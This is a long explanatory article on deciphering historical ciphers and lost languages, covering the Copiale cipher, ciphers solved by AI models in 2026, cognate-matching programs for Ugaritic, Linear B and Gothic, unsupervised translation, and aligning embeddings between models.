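The researchers first guessed that the Roman letters carried the message and that the other signs were there to confuse codebreakers. They tried more than forty languages on the Roman letters alone, and none stood out. Then they treated the whole text as a homophonic cipher. Every reading was still nonsense, but German scored very slightly better than the other languages. That was weak evidence, but the book was in Germany and *Philipp* with a double *p* is a German spelling, so they decided to concentrate on German.

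In German, *c* is almost always followed by *h*. In the cipher, a sign the researchers called *bas* was almost always followed by one they called *hd*, so they tried *c* and *h*. The most common three-sign sequence was *bas*, *hd*, *lam*, and *cht* is common in German, so *lam* was probably *t*. Each letter they identified suggested others, and the groups sped this up. If one sign in a group stood for *i*, the signs grouped with it probably did too. The circumflexed vowels in the cipher all turned out to stand for *e*, which had seven signs in total.

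A partly deciphered line then read *ceremonie?der?aufnahme*, "ceremony of admission", where each question mark stands for an undeciphered Roman letter. The Roman letters were spaces, so the team's original theory was backwards. A German dictionary helped with other signs, including one that stood for *sch*, and a native speaker corrected the remaining mistakes.

The book describes how a secret society admitted new members. Stockholm University's *The Copiale Cipher* identifies the society as the "oculist order" and notes that a parallel manuscript survives in Wolfenbüttel. The 16 transcribed pages contain 10,840 signs. This is about 80 times the rough unicity distance for a cipher of this size, so a completely different German reading is very unlikely.

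### Ciphers solved by AI in 2026

The Copiale team had to do much of this work by hand. In 2026 general-purpose AI models began to do nearly all of it. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of them since mid-September (The Straits Times, *‘Mixed feelings’*, 2026). He said some hard ones could remain unsolved for years because there is less data relevant to solving them.

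One of the solved ciphers is an 1809 letter to Auguste de Marmont, a French general whose army was cut off in Dalmatia. Napoleon had told his stepson Eugène de Beauharnais to send Marmont the positions of the French and allied armies in cipher. *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (Church, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra deciphered the letter in about six hours. Carter Church, an AI engineer, had never broken a cipher before.

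According to Live Science's *'A kind of Rosetta Stone'*, Church gave the model one prompt and one image, a scan from a 1969 French army journal. But the historian Daniel Tant had already published the values of 33 signs, which account for 435 of the letter's 1,300 characters. Linternaute's *Une lettre militaire envoyée sur ordre de Napoléon déchiffrée après 217 ans* (2026) reports that the model found Tant's table during its own research. The model also had help from the letter's first line, which is in plain French.

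GPT-6 Astra had to work out which of 175 handwritten marks were variants of the same sign, as Bennett had done for Linear B, and ended up with 155 signs. It then wrote a program that repeatedly changed the values of the unknown signs and checked whether the result looked more like French, by comparing its groups of three, four and five letters with those in the works of Victor Hugo, Alexandre Dumas and Marmont himself. Some signs kept spoiling otherwise good French, and 29 of these stood for whole words, such as *vous* and *général*. The model checked each proposed value against every other place where the sign occurred.

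Marmont's memoirs might have biased the search towards the kind of text people wrote to Marmont. Antipov (2026) reports in *Историки ждали больше двух веков* that Church therefore repeated the search without Marmont's works or any other texts from the Napoleonic era, and got the same reading. Tomokiyo also checked the solution. The best outside evidence is the surviving correspondence between Napoleon and Eugène. Linternaute reports that it lists the same armies in the same order with similar numbers. GPT-6 Astra may have seen this correspondence in training, but the search program scored only sequences of letters, which gave that knowledge fewer ways to affect the result.

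Church told Live Science that a wrong key had "essentially zero chance" of producing a coherent and historically consistent text. He is surely right about the key as a whole, since the letter is several times longer than its unicity distance, even allowing for the extra uncertainty that word signs add. Individual signs are less certain, especially any that occur only a few times, and Church lists five that could have other values.

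A correct key shows what the sender wrote, which may not be true. The letter tells Marmont that the Russians are marching against Austria. Antipov points out that they weren't, and that Napoleon had recently ordered his side to spread the idea that they soon would.

Counting didn't help with a puzzle that the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart published in 1653, which consists of two lines of 32 numbers. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, asked Anthropic's model to choose an unsolved cipher and solve it. In 44 minutes, the model found that the puzzle came straight after 32 petitions in Urquhart's book. Each number gives the position of a word in the corresponding petition, and the first letters of these words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II. The number 5 stands for *o* in the first petition and *n* in the thirteenth, so its frequency doesn't show which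 letter it represents.

This solution is convincing even though the message has only 64 letters, because the rule leaves almost nothing to adjust. Jaff had to count a Latin phrase as one word in one place, but otherwise the book determines every letter. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) mentions an unsourced Wikipedia claim that the original edition doesn't have the puzzle in that place. Jaff used an 1834 edition. If the claim is right, it is unclear who added the numbers, but they would still spell the prayer.

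GPT-6 Astra also solved two German military messages. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) describes one from the First World War, for which a list of known keys from other messages was available. According to Tech Times' *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026), the model used a historical keyword, and the contents matched naval records from 1918. The other was a 1941 message from the Enigma cipher machine. Actu Alt Plus' *Enigma* (2026) reports that the model found the key in two days with a program it wrote, and that twelve other messages remain unbroken.

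Not every AI-assisted reading has checks like these. Láng, in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology*, suggests classifying ciphers by how far anyone can confirm their solutions. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Historical Cryptology (HistoCrypt 2026)* describes a harder case, a possible medieval Czech prayer. A codebreaking program produced a string of letters without spaces, and a language model helped divide it into words. The paper treats the reading as unconfirmed until specialists in Czech and related languages have examined it. This is sensible because a solver who can choose word divisions and old spellings has extra freedom that the basic unicity formula doesn't include.

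### A key is not a dictionary

Michael Rowe, a historian at King's College London, compared the Marmont solution to the Rosetta Stone. The comparison fits in one way, because historians already knew roughly what the letter should say. But the Rosetta Stone helped scholars recover a language they couldn't read, and Marmont's letter was in French. The key turns the signs into French words, but a reader who doesn't know French can't learn from the key what those words mean.

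The 2006 program recovered most of the opening of *Don Quixote* from letter statistics alone, with no dictionary and no information about what any Spanish word refers to. A reader who knows Spanish can supply the meaning of *hidalgo*, a minor nobleman, but the program's table only matches letters with signs.

The Copiale book has a few words that the key didn't recover. Eight large signs seem to stand for people and organisations that the society wanted to keep especially secret. In the researchers' translation, with numerals in place of two of these signs, "the 9 asks him whether he desires to be 2". A reader can tell from the surrounding German that a 9 is someone who presides over the ceremony and that a candidate can become a 2, but the researchers couldn't work out which words the two signs replaced.

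## Can an algorithm decipher a lost language?

The ciphers in the previous section encoded Spanish, German and French, so a program could check its guesses against other texts in those languages. A lost language has no readable texts to compare with. The closest substitute is a related language, whose words have diverged from the lost language's over centuries.

Computer scientists have written programs that look for cognates in a lost language and a known relative. They test these programs mostly on languages that scholars can already read, where they can check the answers. *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment* (Snyder, Barzilay and Knight, 2010) matched Ugaritic with Hebrew. *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) also matched Linear B with Greek. *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior* (Luo, Hartmann and colleagues,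 2020) covered texts without clear word divisions, including some in Gothic, an early Germanic language.

None of these programs started from the signs alone. The researchers supplied the following:

| Program | Lost language | Known language | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder and colleagues, 2010 | 7,386 different Ugaritic words | Words of the Hebrew Bible, with stems, endings and parts of speech marked | Ugaritic has eight more letters than Hebrew |
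| Luo and colleagues, 2019 | 919 Linear B words | 455 Greek names, each with a match among the 919 words | A sign usually stands for two Greek letters; how many pairs to look for |
| Luo and colleagues, 2020 | Gothic text of 40,518 words, with some or all of the spaces missing | 529 to 627 word stems from a related language, with their pronunciation | How much of the text should have a match |

People had also chosen the related language and worked out which marks were variants of the same sign.

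### Ugaritic and Hebrew

Snyder and colleagues explain their idea with three English words written in an invented script of numerals: 15234, 1525 and 4352. The first two begin with 152 and end in 34 and 5 respectively. A reader who knows that the language is close to English might guess that these endings are *-ed* and *-s*. That makes 4352 *des?*, which is probably *desk*. If 2 is *k*, then 152 is *?sk*, or *ask*.

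The program makes guesses of this kind about letters and words at the same time. It splits each Ugaritic word into a stem and any prefix or suffix, and pairs each part with a Hebrew one. The probability of pairing two particular stems is proportional to

(*c* + *αq*) / (*n* + *α*)

Here *n* is the number of other words the program has analysed, and *c* is how many of them already use this pair of stems. *q* measures how well the letters of the two stems correspond, and *α* is a fixed number that sets how much weight *q* gets.

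Suppose *n* is 100, *α* is 10 and *q* is 0.125. A pair that five other words already use gets (5 + 1.25) / 110, or 5.7%. A new pair whose letters correspond equally well gets 1.1%, and a new pair with a *q* of 0.001 gets 0.009%. The program goes through the words repeatedly, each time choosing a new analysis for each word at random in proportion to these probabilities. A good guess about one word improves the letter correspondences, which then affect the other words.

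The program also assumes that each Ugaritic letter corresponds to very few Hebrew ones. Without this assumption, the share of cognates translated correctly fell from 60.4% to 46.1%.

For comparison, the researchers tried the method that Knight and colleagues had used on the enciphered *Don Quixote*. It found the right Hebrew equivalents for 22 of the 30 Ugaritic letters, but translated only 29% of the cognates. The new program, which used those results as its starting point, got 29 letters right and missed only a very rare one.

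The 60.4% figure covers only the 2,155 words with a known Hebrew cognate, which are less than a third of the Ugaritic vocabulary. The program therefore translated about 1,300 words correctly, or 18% of the vocabulary. The words without a known Hebrew cognate include names and words related to ones in other Semitic languages. The program ruled out a Hebrew match only when one was very unlikely, so a user would have found the correct pairs mixed with many false ones.

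### Linear B and Greek

Luo and colleagues' 2019 program alternates between two steps. First, a neural network learns to spell the undeciphered words in the letters of the known language. Then the program pairs undeciphered words with known words, and the network trains on those pairs.

Suppose the known words are *man*, *met* and *dog*, and the unread words are 123, 145 and 678, which the network currently spells as *mat*, *min* and *dug*. The penalty for matching a known word with an unread one is their edit distance, the number of letters that must be changed, added or removed to turn one spelling into the other.

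| Unread word | Current spelling | *man* | *met* | *dog* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | *mat* | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 145 | *min* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 678 | *dug* | 3 | 3 | 1 |

On its own, 123 could equally well be *man* or *met*. But 145 is closer to *man*, and each word can belong to only one pair. The set of three pairs with the smallest total distance, 3, is therefore 123 with *met*, 145 with *man* and 678 with *dog*. When the network trains on these pairs, it learns that 2 is *e*, 4 is *a* and 7 is *o*, which corrects all three of its mistakes.

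Mathematicians call this a minimum-cost flow problem, because it resembles sending a fluid through a network of pipes at the lowest total cost. Each pipe carries at most one unit, so no word is used twice. The number of units sent determines the number of word pairs, and the program leaves the remaining words unmatched.

On the Linear B test, the program correctly matched 67.3% of the 455 Greek names. Roughly half of the 919 Linear B words had no match among those names. In an easier test, where every word had a Greek counterpart, accuracy was 84.7%.

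The researchers used names to imitate Ventris, who began with the names of Cretan towns. But Ventris had to guess which names to look for, and he couldn't be sure that any of them appeared on the tablets. The researchers took their names from a modern dictionary of Linear B, which exists only because Ventris succeeded.

The program also depended heavily on assumptions about how languages change. It scored 65.9% on Ugaritic without the detailed information about Hebrew stems and endings that the 2010 program had. The score fell to zero when the researchers removed the assumption that letters stay in roughly the same order in both cognates, and to 8.6% when they removed the flow step.

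### Texts without spaces

Many ancient scribes left out word divisions or used them inconsistently, so the 2020 program has to find the words while it matches them. It tries different ways of dividing a line into words and can leave some letters unmatched.

The program also uses facts about pronunciation. The sounds *b* and *p* are both made by closing the lips, and differ mainly in whether the vocal cords vibrate. Over time one can easily turn into the other, while *k* is unlikely to turn into *m*. The program represents each sound by features such as these, so evidence that a sign corresponds to *b* also makes *p* more plausible. In a test with Gothic and Old Norse, where a quarter of the spaces were missing, using these features raised the score from 30.7% to 43.5%.

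These scores are generous, because the program gets credit if the right stem is among its ten best suggestions. For the end of the Gothic string *þammuhsaminhaidau*, it suggested *xaið*, the correct stem, but also *raið* and *braið*. Someone working on an unread text would have to choose among them.

The researchers also tested the program on Iberian, a language of ancient Spain that scholars can pronounce but mostly can't understand. A Roman bronze tablet records a grant of citizenship to Iberian soldiers, so scholars know the Latin spellings of some Iberian names. The program used a list of 64 Latin forms to look for parts of such names in Iberian inscriptions. The right answer was among its top ten suggestions 60% of the time, or 75% when it was given the sounds of the Iberian signs. The result is useful, but scholars had already identified the names.

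### Matching cognates and translating texts

MIT News publicised the research in *Translating lost languages using machine learning*. In 2020 Richard Sproat, who had also taken part in the Indus dispute, published a critical post under the same title with a question mark added. Tamburini (2025), in *On automatic decipherment of lost ancient scripts*, agrees with Sproat that such tools can help specialists but can't replace the people who guide the work and interpret the results.

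Regina Barzilay, who worked on all three programs, had described the first in similar terms. Stark's *Computing Ugaritic* quotes an MIT press release in which Barzilay calls it "a powerful tool that can aid the human decipherment process". The disagreement therefore seems to be more about the headline than about what the programs can do.

The word "translating" is misleading because cognates can have different meanings. German *sterben* and English *starve* come from the same word, but *sterben* means "die". A program that paired them would be scored as correct, but a reader who took *sterben* to mean "starve" would misunderstand the sentence it appeared in.

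Grammar also causes errors. The 2010 program's most common mistake was to confuse the Ugaritic plural ending *-m* with a Hebrew ending that means "their". The surrounding sentence would often show which ending was right, but the program worked only from a list of words. Snyder and colleagues note that many words can be understood only in context, even by someone who knows all the letters.

As with the cipher programs, a person who knows the other language also has to supply the meanings.

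### Shorter word lists

Neural networks usually need a lot of data, and most unread scripts offer little. Tamburini instead treats assigning the signs as an optimization problem in which lower scores are better. For each assignment, his program spells out the lost words and finds the lowest-scoring way to pair them with known words. It then adds a penalty for every lost sign without a value and every known sign used more than once.

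The program improves the assignment by swapping two entries at a time. It keeps any swap that lowers the total cost, and sometimes keeps one that raises it, to avoid getting stuck on an assignment that no single swap can improve. It keeps fewer of these cost-raising swaps as the search goes on. This method is called simulated annealing, after the slow cooling of metal. Tamburini runs 16 searches in parallel, and each takes account of how well the others are doing.

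He compared his program with the 2019 one, after removing information that a real decipherer wouldn't have, such as the number of cognates. These are five of his seven tests, with scores averaged over four runs:

| Languages | True pairs | 2019 program | Tamburini's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic and Hebrew | 2,214 | 87.6% | 74.7% |
| Cypriot syllabic script and Greek | 693 | 75.9% | 86.3% |
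| Linear B and Greek names | 455 | 67.9% | 83.4% |
| Phoenician and Ugaritic | 105 | 71.2% | 80.5% |
| Luwian and Hittite | 60 | 18.2% | 47.5% |

The neural network did better only with the longest lists. The Ugaritic scores are higher than the earlier 65.9% partly because Tamburini left out most of the Hebrew words that had no Ugaritic match.

Both programs did worst on Luwian and Hittite, two related languages of ancient Turkey, even though the test used the same script for both languages. The programs had only 60 pairs of matching words to learn from, along with 75 words that had no match. The 2019 program produced meaningful results on this test only after Tamburini gave it the expected number of cognates.

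Tamburini couldn't reproduce all the published results of the 2019 program. In the easier Linear B test he got 75.8% instead of 84.7%, though his result for the names, 67.9%, was close to the published 67.3%. He suspects that the published figures were the best of many attempts. Luo and colleagues do say that they restarted the program and kept the best run, but they chose it by the program's own measure of success. A decipherer could do the same, because that measure doesn't require knowing the answers.

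### Language models and unread scripts

Large language models are difficult to test on solved scripts, because a model that reads Linear B correctly may have learned the answer from books about Ventris. *Reasoning Over the Glyphs* (January 2025) instead tests text-only models and models that accept images on puzzles about rare writing systems, most of which a model would seldom have seen in training. Its results are weak evidence about the newer models of late 2026. A puzzle is also easier than a real decipherment in one respect, because its author has made sure that the clues are sufficient.

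Researchers have also applied AI to the oldest Chinese characters, which diviners carved on bones and turtle shells more than 3,000 years ago. Scholars can read many of them and know the language is an early form of Chinese. In one method, a model describes a character's parts and their arrangement, which can help link it to a later character. According to *Towards Computational Chinese Paleography* (2026), a program trained only on later scripts could break down the structure of these older characters. But the review finds that such systems are still of limited use to experts trying to decipher characters nobody has read before.

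AI has been more successful at filling gaps in texts whose language is known. Ithaca, a neural network for damaged Greek inscriptions, suggests missing text and estimates where and when an inscription was made. Long Now's *The Codes AI Can't Crack* points out that Ithaca was trained on tens of thousands of inscriptions, while undeciphered scripts have at most a few thousand and sometimes only hundreds.

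As of 5 December 2026, no algorithm has deciphered a previously unread script to specialists' satisfaction. National Geographic reported on 4 December that the meaning of the Indus signs was still a mystery, and AI-assisted readings of those signs and of Linear A remain unconfirmed.

Algorithms have helped with smaller problems in unread scripts, including two that did not require a related language. In 2021, Tamburini and colleagues used one to propose values for the fraction signs of Linear A. In 2022, he and others used a neural network to study Cypro-Minoan, a script of Bronze Age Cyprus that some scholars had divided into three. Their results suggest that it was a single script whose signs look different mainly because scribes wrote on different kinds of objects.

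### When the related language is distant or wrong

In the Gothic tests, the program's success depended heavily on which known language it compared Gothic with. The researchers tried Proto-Germanic, the ancestor of Gothic, and two more distant relatives, Old Norse and Old English. The table gives the share of cases in which the right answer was among the program's top ten suggestions.

| What the program had | Proto-Germanic | Old Norse | Old English |
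|---|---|---|---|
| No spaces, and no sound values for Gothic letters | 82.0% | 21.3% | 4.6% |
| All the spaces, but no sound values | 86.5% | 55.8% | 47.2% |
| No spaces, but all the sound values | 86.3% | 59.7% | 49.7% |

The program needed neither spaces nor sounds when it had a close relative to work from, but with Old English it needed at least one of them to find even half of the answers. The Proto-Germanic result also makes the program look better than it is. No texts in that language survive, so linguists reconstructed its words by comparing its descendants, and Gothic was one of their main sources.

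If the known language is unrelated, there are no cognates to find, but a program may still return a list of pairs. The 2019 program looks for a set number of pairs, and the 2020 program is penalized for leaving too much of the text unmatched. The false readings of Raghavendra's emblems show how convincing such output can look.

A decipherer can't measure accuracy on an unread text, so they need another way to tell when they are comparing it with the wrong language. Luo and colleagues propose comparing candidate languages by how much of the text a program can match with each one and the program's confidence in those matches. This measure ranked the right language first for both Gothic and Ugaritic.

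The Gothic comparison was not quite fair, because the Germanic word lists contained only words with known Gothic relatives, while the lists for most other languages contained common words from the Book of Genesis. This gave the Germanic languages an advantage they could not have in a real decipherment, where nobody knows in advance which words are related.

For Iberian, no language clearly stood out. Basque did slightly better than the others, which the researchers attribute to its similar sounds and possibly a few shared number words. This fits the prevailing view that Iberian has no known relative. But the program would probably have given much the same result if Iberian had a relative missing from the list.

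## Can two languages be matched from separate texts?

The programs in the previous section compared the spelling of related words. Unsupervised translation compares how people use words in the two languages and ignores spelling. It needs a large amount of text in each language, but no dictionary, cognates or parallel data (texts matched as translations of each other).

With a large collection of English text, a program can compare the unknown language with English, which the reader of *mip* and *tor* in the first section could not do. If people write about cats in much the same way in both languages, the program might work out which unknown word means "cat".

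### Two clouds of words

An embedding gives each word a position in space, so the words of a language form a cloud of points. In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) credit Tomas Mikolov and others with noticing in 2013 that these clouds have similar shapes in different languages, even distant ones such as English and Vietnamese. Mikolov's team used 5,000 known word pairs to map one cloud onto another, and could then translate a new word by finding the nearest word in the other cloud.

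To do this without known pairs, a program has to guess how far to rotate one cloud and then improve the guess. Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, and a direction, like a compass bearing, is enough to describe each word. Four words in an unread language, P, Q, R and S, lie at 70°, 95°, 163° and 272°. The program starts by rotating the English words by 62°.

| English word | Direction | After a turn of 62° | Nearest unread word |
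|---|---|---|---|
| *cat* | 0° | 62° | P (70°) |
| *dog* | 20° | 82° | P (70°) |
| *boat* | 90° | 152° | R (163°) |
| *king* | 200° | 262° | S (272°) |

*Cat* and *dog* are both closest to P. But P is closer to *cat*, so the program keeps that pair and sets *dog* aside for now. The three remaining pairs would need turns of 70°, 73° and 72°, so the program changes the rotation to about 72°. This moves *dog* to 92°, where its nearest neighbour is Q.

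A bad first guess can lead to the wrong answer. If the program had started with a turn of 180°, the same steps would have matched *cat* with R, *boat* with S and *king* with P, and repeating them wouldn't have helped. But those pairs are about 25° apart on average, compared with 1.5° for the four correct pairs, so a program can try several starting points and keep the best fit, as the method in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (2018) does. If the words had been evenly spaced in both languages, four different rotations would have fitted perfectly, a problem discussed in the next section.

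Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the program can't simply average angles. Instead it puts the embeddings of the matched words into two matrices, *X* and *Y*, with one column per word. The rotation *W* that brings *WX* as close as possible to *Y* is the solution of the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

*W* = *UV*ᵀ, where *UΣV*ᵀ is the singular value decomposition of *YX*ᵀ

The decomposition splits *YX*ᵀ into a rotation, a stretch (*Σ*) and another rotation. Leaving out the stretch gives a *W* that rotates and may also reflect the whole cloud without changing the distances between its words.

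### Word translation without a dictionary

Conneau and colleagues tried this on embeddings with 300 dimensions, trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. They found a first rotation by training one program to distinguish rotated English embeddings from real Spanish ones, while another adjusted the rotation to make this harder. They then refined the rotation with the Procrustes solution, using frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours. They also corrected for "hubs", words that lie close to many others and so produce false matches.

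For each of 1,500 English words, the program had to pick a translation from 200,000 candidates. The table compares its accuracy with that of a similar method that started from a 5,000-word dictionary.

| From English to | No dictionary | With a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
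| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

The dictionary made almost no difference for the first three languages. Even the Chinese result is far better than chance, which shows that the arrangement of words in separate texts contains a lot of information about which words are translations of each other.

*Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (Lample, Conneau and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach from words to sentences. Systems of this kind start from the matched words and then train on their own translations. For example, they translate a Spanish sentence into rough English and learn to recover the original Spanish from it.

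### Where the matching fails

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the same program on other languages. They also tried the simpler method of taking words spelled the same in both languages as the first pairs and then applying the Procrustes step.

| Languages | No known pairs | Identical words as first pairs |
|---|---|---|
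| English to Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English to Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% |
| English to Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| English to Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English to Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English to Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English to Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Estonian to Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |

The researchers tried a larger Finnish collection, of 1.7 billion words, but accuracy was still zero. The program could match Finnish and Estonian with each other, but the researchers suspected that the many forms of words in these languages made them hard to match with English.

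Subject matter was just as important. The researchers took texts from Wikipedia, the European Parliament and medical documents. English and Spanish matched well when both came from the same source, but accuracy was close to zero when the sources differed, such as parliament for English and medicine for Spanish. Limiting each Wikipedia collection to 1.1 million sentences cut the Spanish score from 81% to 47%. Accuracy also fell to zero when the researchers used different algorithms for the English and Spanish embeddings.

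In some of these failures, a usable rotation existed but the program without known pairs didn't find it. For Finnish, for example, using words identical in both languages led to a rotation that translated 28% of the test words. With different random starting values, the program did roughly as well on Finnish, Estonian and Greek as on Turkish in about one run in ten.

But the clouds can differ in shape, however good the search is. Søgaard and colleagues took the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations, and linked each noun to its nearest neighbours. The two networks of links didn't match. Across the eight language pairs in the table, a measure of how much such networks differed was closely related to the program's accuracy (a correlation of 0.89).

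Much larger systems also confuse words that appear in similar contexts. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (Bapna, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google system that had parallel data for around 100 languages but only separate, untranslated text for about 1,000 others. It worked well enough for Google to add 24 languages to Google Translate, but it also mistranslated "tiger" as "miniature crocodile". Tigers and crocodiles are both dangerous animals, so people probably write similar things about them.

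Researchers are still improving unsupervised translation, though recent gains have been small. Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, combined several systems and raised scores by an average of 1.7 points out of 100 when translating from English and 0.67 when translating into English.

### Hidden anchors

Conneau and colleagues' program never compared spellings, but several rival methods did. One began with numerals, which look the same in many languages, and could work with as few as twenty matching pairs. Søgaard and colleagues used words spelled identically in both languages, including many names and loanwords. These words helped even with Greek, presumably because Greek articles contain numerals and foreign names in Latin letters. Decipherers have used names and numerals in much the same way.

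Using Wikipedia in both languages also helps, because its editions cover many of the same subjects. When Conneau and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with other web text, translation accuracy from English to Italian fell from 66.2% to 45.1%. They attribute most of the difference to the change of texts.

These conditions differ greatly from those of a decipherment. The results for Spanish were worse because the collection had only 1.1 million sentences, which is still far more text than survives in Linear A. Bender's imagined Thai library would have enough text. A patient reader might match it with a similar library of English books, but would then be relying on English as an anchor.

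### A library from another planet

Suppose astronomers receive an alien message with as much text as a large language model's training data, but no pictures or translations. Engineers train a single model on this text and a similar amount of English, and it learns to continue both. Could it also translate the alien text into English?

The answer depends partly on what the aliens write about. Their texts on arithmetic or the chemical elements might have much the same structure as ours, but those on food or family life might not. It also depends on whether ordinary training would lead the model to connect two languages that do match. Researchers have tested this using English and a disguised copy of it, which match perfectly.

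K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, replaced every character in English Wikipedia with a different one. They then trained BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words, on this disguised English and ordinary Spanish. The disguise removed all shared spellings and would also have hidden any translations in the articles. Next, they used disguised English to teach the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it in Spanish. It was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% when the English was undisguised. Guessing would give about 33%.

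The model depended on which words occurred together and, to a lesser extent, on their order. Shuffling the words within sentences during the initial training lowered the Spanish score to 62.5%. Replacing the Spanish text with random words that had the right frequencies lowered it to 35.4%, barely better than guessing.

A later experiment was less encouraging. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained small models on two copies of English that shared no tokens. They assigned each passage at random to one copy, so neither copy contained translations of passages in the other. With equal amounts of each, a word and its counterpart in the other copy had an average cosine similarity of only 0.02, so the model had hardly connected them. It also predicted text slightly worse than a model trained on one copy with half as much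 text.

When the split between the copies was 90% to 10%, the average similarity between them rose to 0.28, and the model learned the rarer copy about as well as if it had seen twice as much of it. This may be because a model with plenty of text in both copies can learn each separately, while one with little text in the second gains more from reusing what it learned from the first. The researchers couldn't establish whether imbalance has the same effect on real languages.

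The two experiments differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why BERT did better. One possible reason is that its two languages still shared some special tokens, such as the one that marks a missing word. Schäfer and colleagues mention earlier evidence that such tokens can act as anchors. But *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) also used two copies of English and found that separate tokens alone were enough to keep a model's knowledge of the two copies apart.

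A model trained on English and the alien text might therefore become fluent in both without being able to translate between them. People would then have to look for a match deliberately, perhaps by rotating one set of embeddings onto the other. Something like this has worked on a small scale. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) translated messages from a language that AI agents had developed to communicate about pictures, without using matched pairs. The results were modest but well above the baseline. However, the subject matter was limited, which makes matching easier than it would be for a whole alien library.

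### Accidental translations

Chatbots translate well, often without being trained specifically to do so. But ordinary training data contains many translations, so this ability doesn't show that language models can match human languages from separate texts.

In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) found more than 30 million pairs of translated sentences in the 780 billion tokens used to train PaLM, a Google language model. The pairs, which nobody had included on purpose, covered English and each of the 44 other languages checked.

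The researchers then trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained translations, which made up 0.5% of the data. They measured translation quality by BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. For translation from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, removing these passages lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's average score from 12.5 to 5.1. An 8-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2.

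The larger model may have needed fewer translations, or it may have been better at using other clues. Another model of that size, trained almost entirely on English, still scored 17.3. It could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, which suggests that it benefited from shared spellings and from foreign text that the filters had missed.

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed every document they could find that mixed languages, about 2% of the total. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English paired with French, German or Spanish.

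| Training data | Average BLEU score |
|---|---|
| All documents | 22.3 |
| No mixed-language documents | 9.8 |
| Only the translated documents put back | 20.2 |
| Only other related mixed-language text put back | 12.4 |

Part of the drop came from models answering in the wrong language. Without the mixed documents, only 44% of the supposed German translations were in German. The ones in German tended to lose detail. In one example, "kids" became *Familie* ("family").

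The models still represented whole sentences and their translations in similar ways. In a middle layer, the closest match to a sentence was its translation 92.5% of the time, down from 93.7%. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7% to 55.1%. The models therefore seem to have matched the general content of sentences from separate texts, but needed examples to find the exact words. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) also reports that models translated words more accurately if the words had accidentally appeared in bilingual text.

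This test still left some clues to how the languages correspond. French, German and Spanish share an alphabet with English, along with many names and related words, and the filters may have missed some translations. The same caution applies to *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), which compared four models with between 0% and 5% added translations in their training data and found partly shared representations in all of them.

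*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) proposes an explanation for such sharing. It treats a sentence as the product of several levels of rules. Different languages partly share the upper levels, which are closer to the content, but not the lower levels, which produce the words. A model that learns these levels would represent translations similarly in some layers and still keep track of which language it was using. This would help in the alien case only if the aliens' upper-level rules resembled ours.

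### Two models of one language

Matching has worked much better between different models of the same language. Text-embedding models turn whole passages into lists of numbers, but each model has its own coordinates, so numbers from different models can't be compared directly.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced vec2vec, a program that converts one model's embeddings into another's without matched pairs. They trained it on embeddings of two sets of a million passages, with no passage in both. Like Conneau and colleagues, they used a second program trained to distinguish converted embeddings from real ones. They also trained vec2vec to recover the original embedding when converting it back, and to preserve the similarities between embeddings.

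In the main tests, vec2vec had to place each passage closer to its true counterpart than to any of about 8,000 others. It succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Some pairs were so alike that their embeddings could be compared directly, but vec2vec also worked on pairs where direct comparison was no better than chance.

Unfamiliar subject matter was a problem here too. The researchers trained vec2vec on questions and Wikipedia answers. When they tried it on medical records, success ranged from 100% for two very similar models to 1% for one of the other pairs. Training was also unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result.

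Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced most of this with a simpler procedure:

1. Sort each model's embeddings into clusters, which should roughly correspond to topics.
2. Match the two sets of clusters by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others in its own set.
3. Use the matched clusters as landmarks to find passages in the two sets that probably have similar content.
4. Calculate a rotation from these approximate pairs with the Procrustes solution, and refine it by repeated matching.

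Dar reports that this method is at least as accurate as vec2vec, uses about 60,000 embeddings instead of 2 million, and runs on an ordinary processor. The conversion is close to a pure rotation, so the two clouds of embeddings must already have had nearly the same shape.

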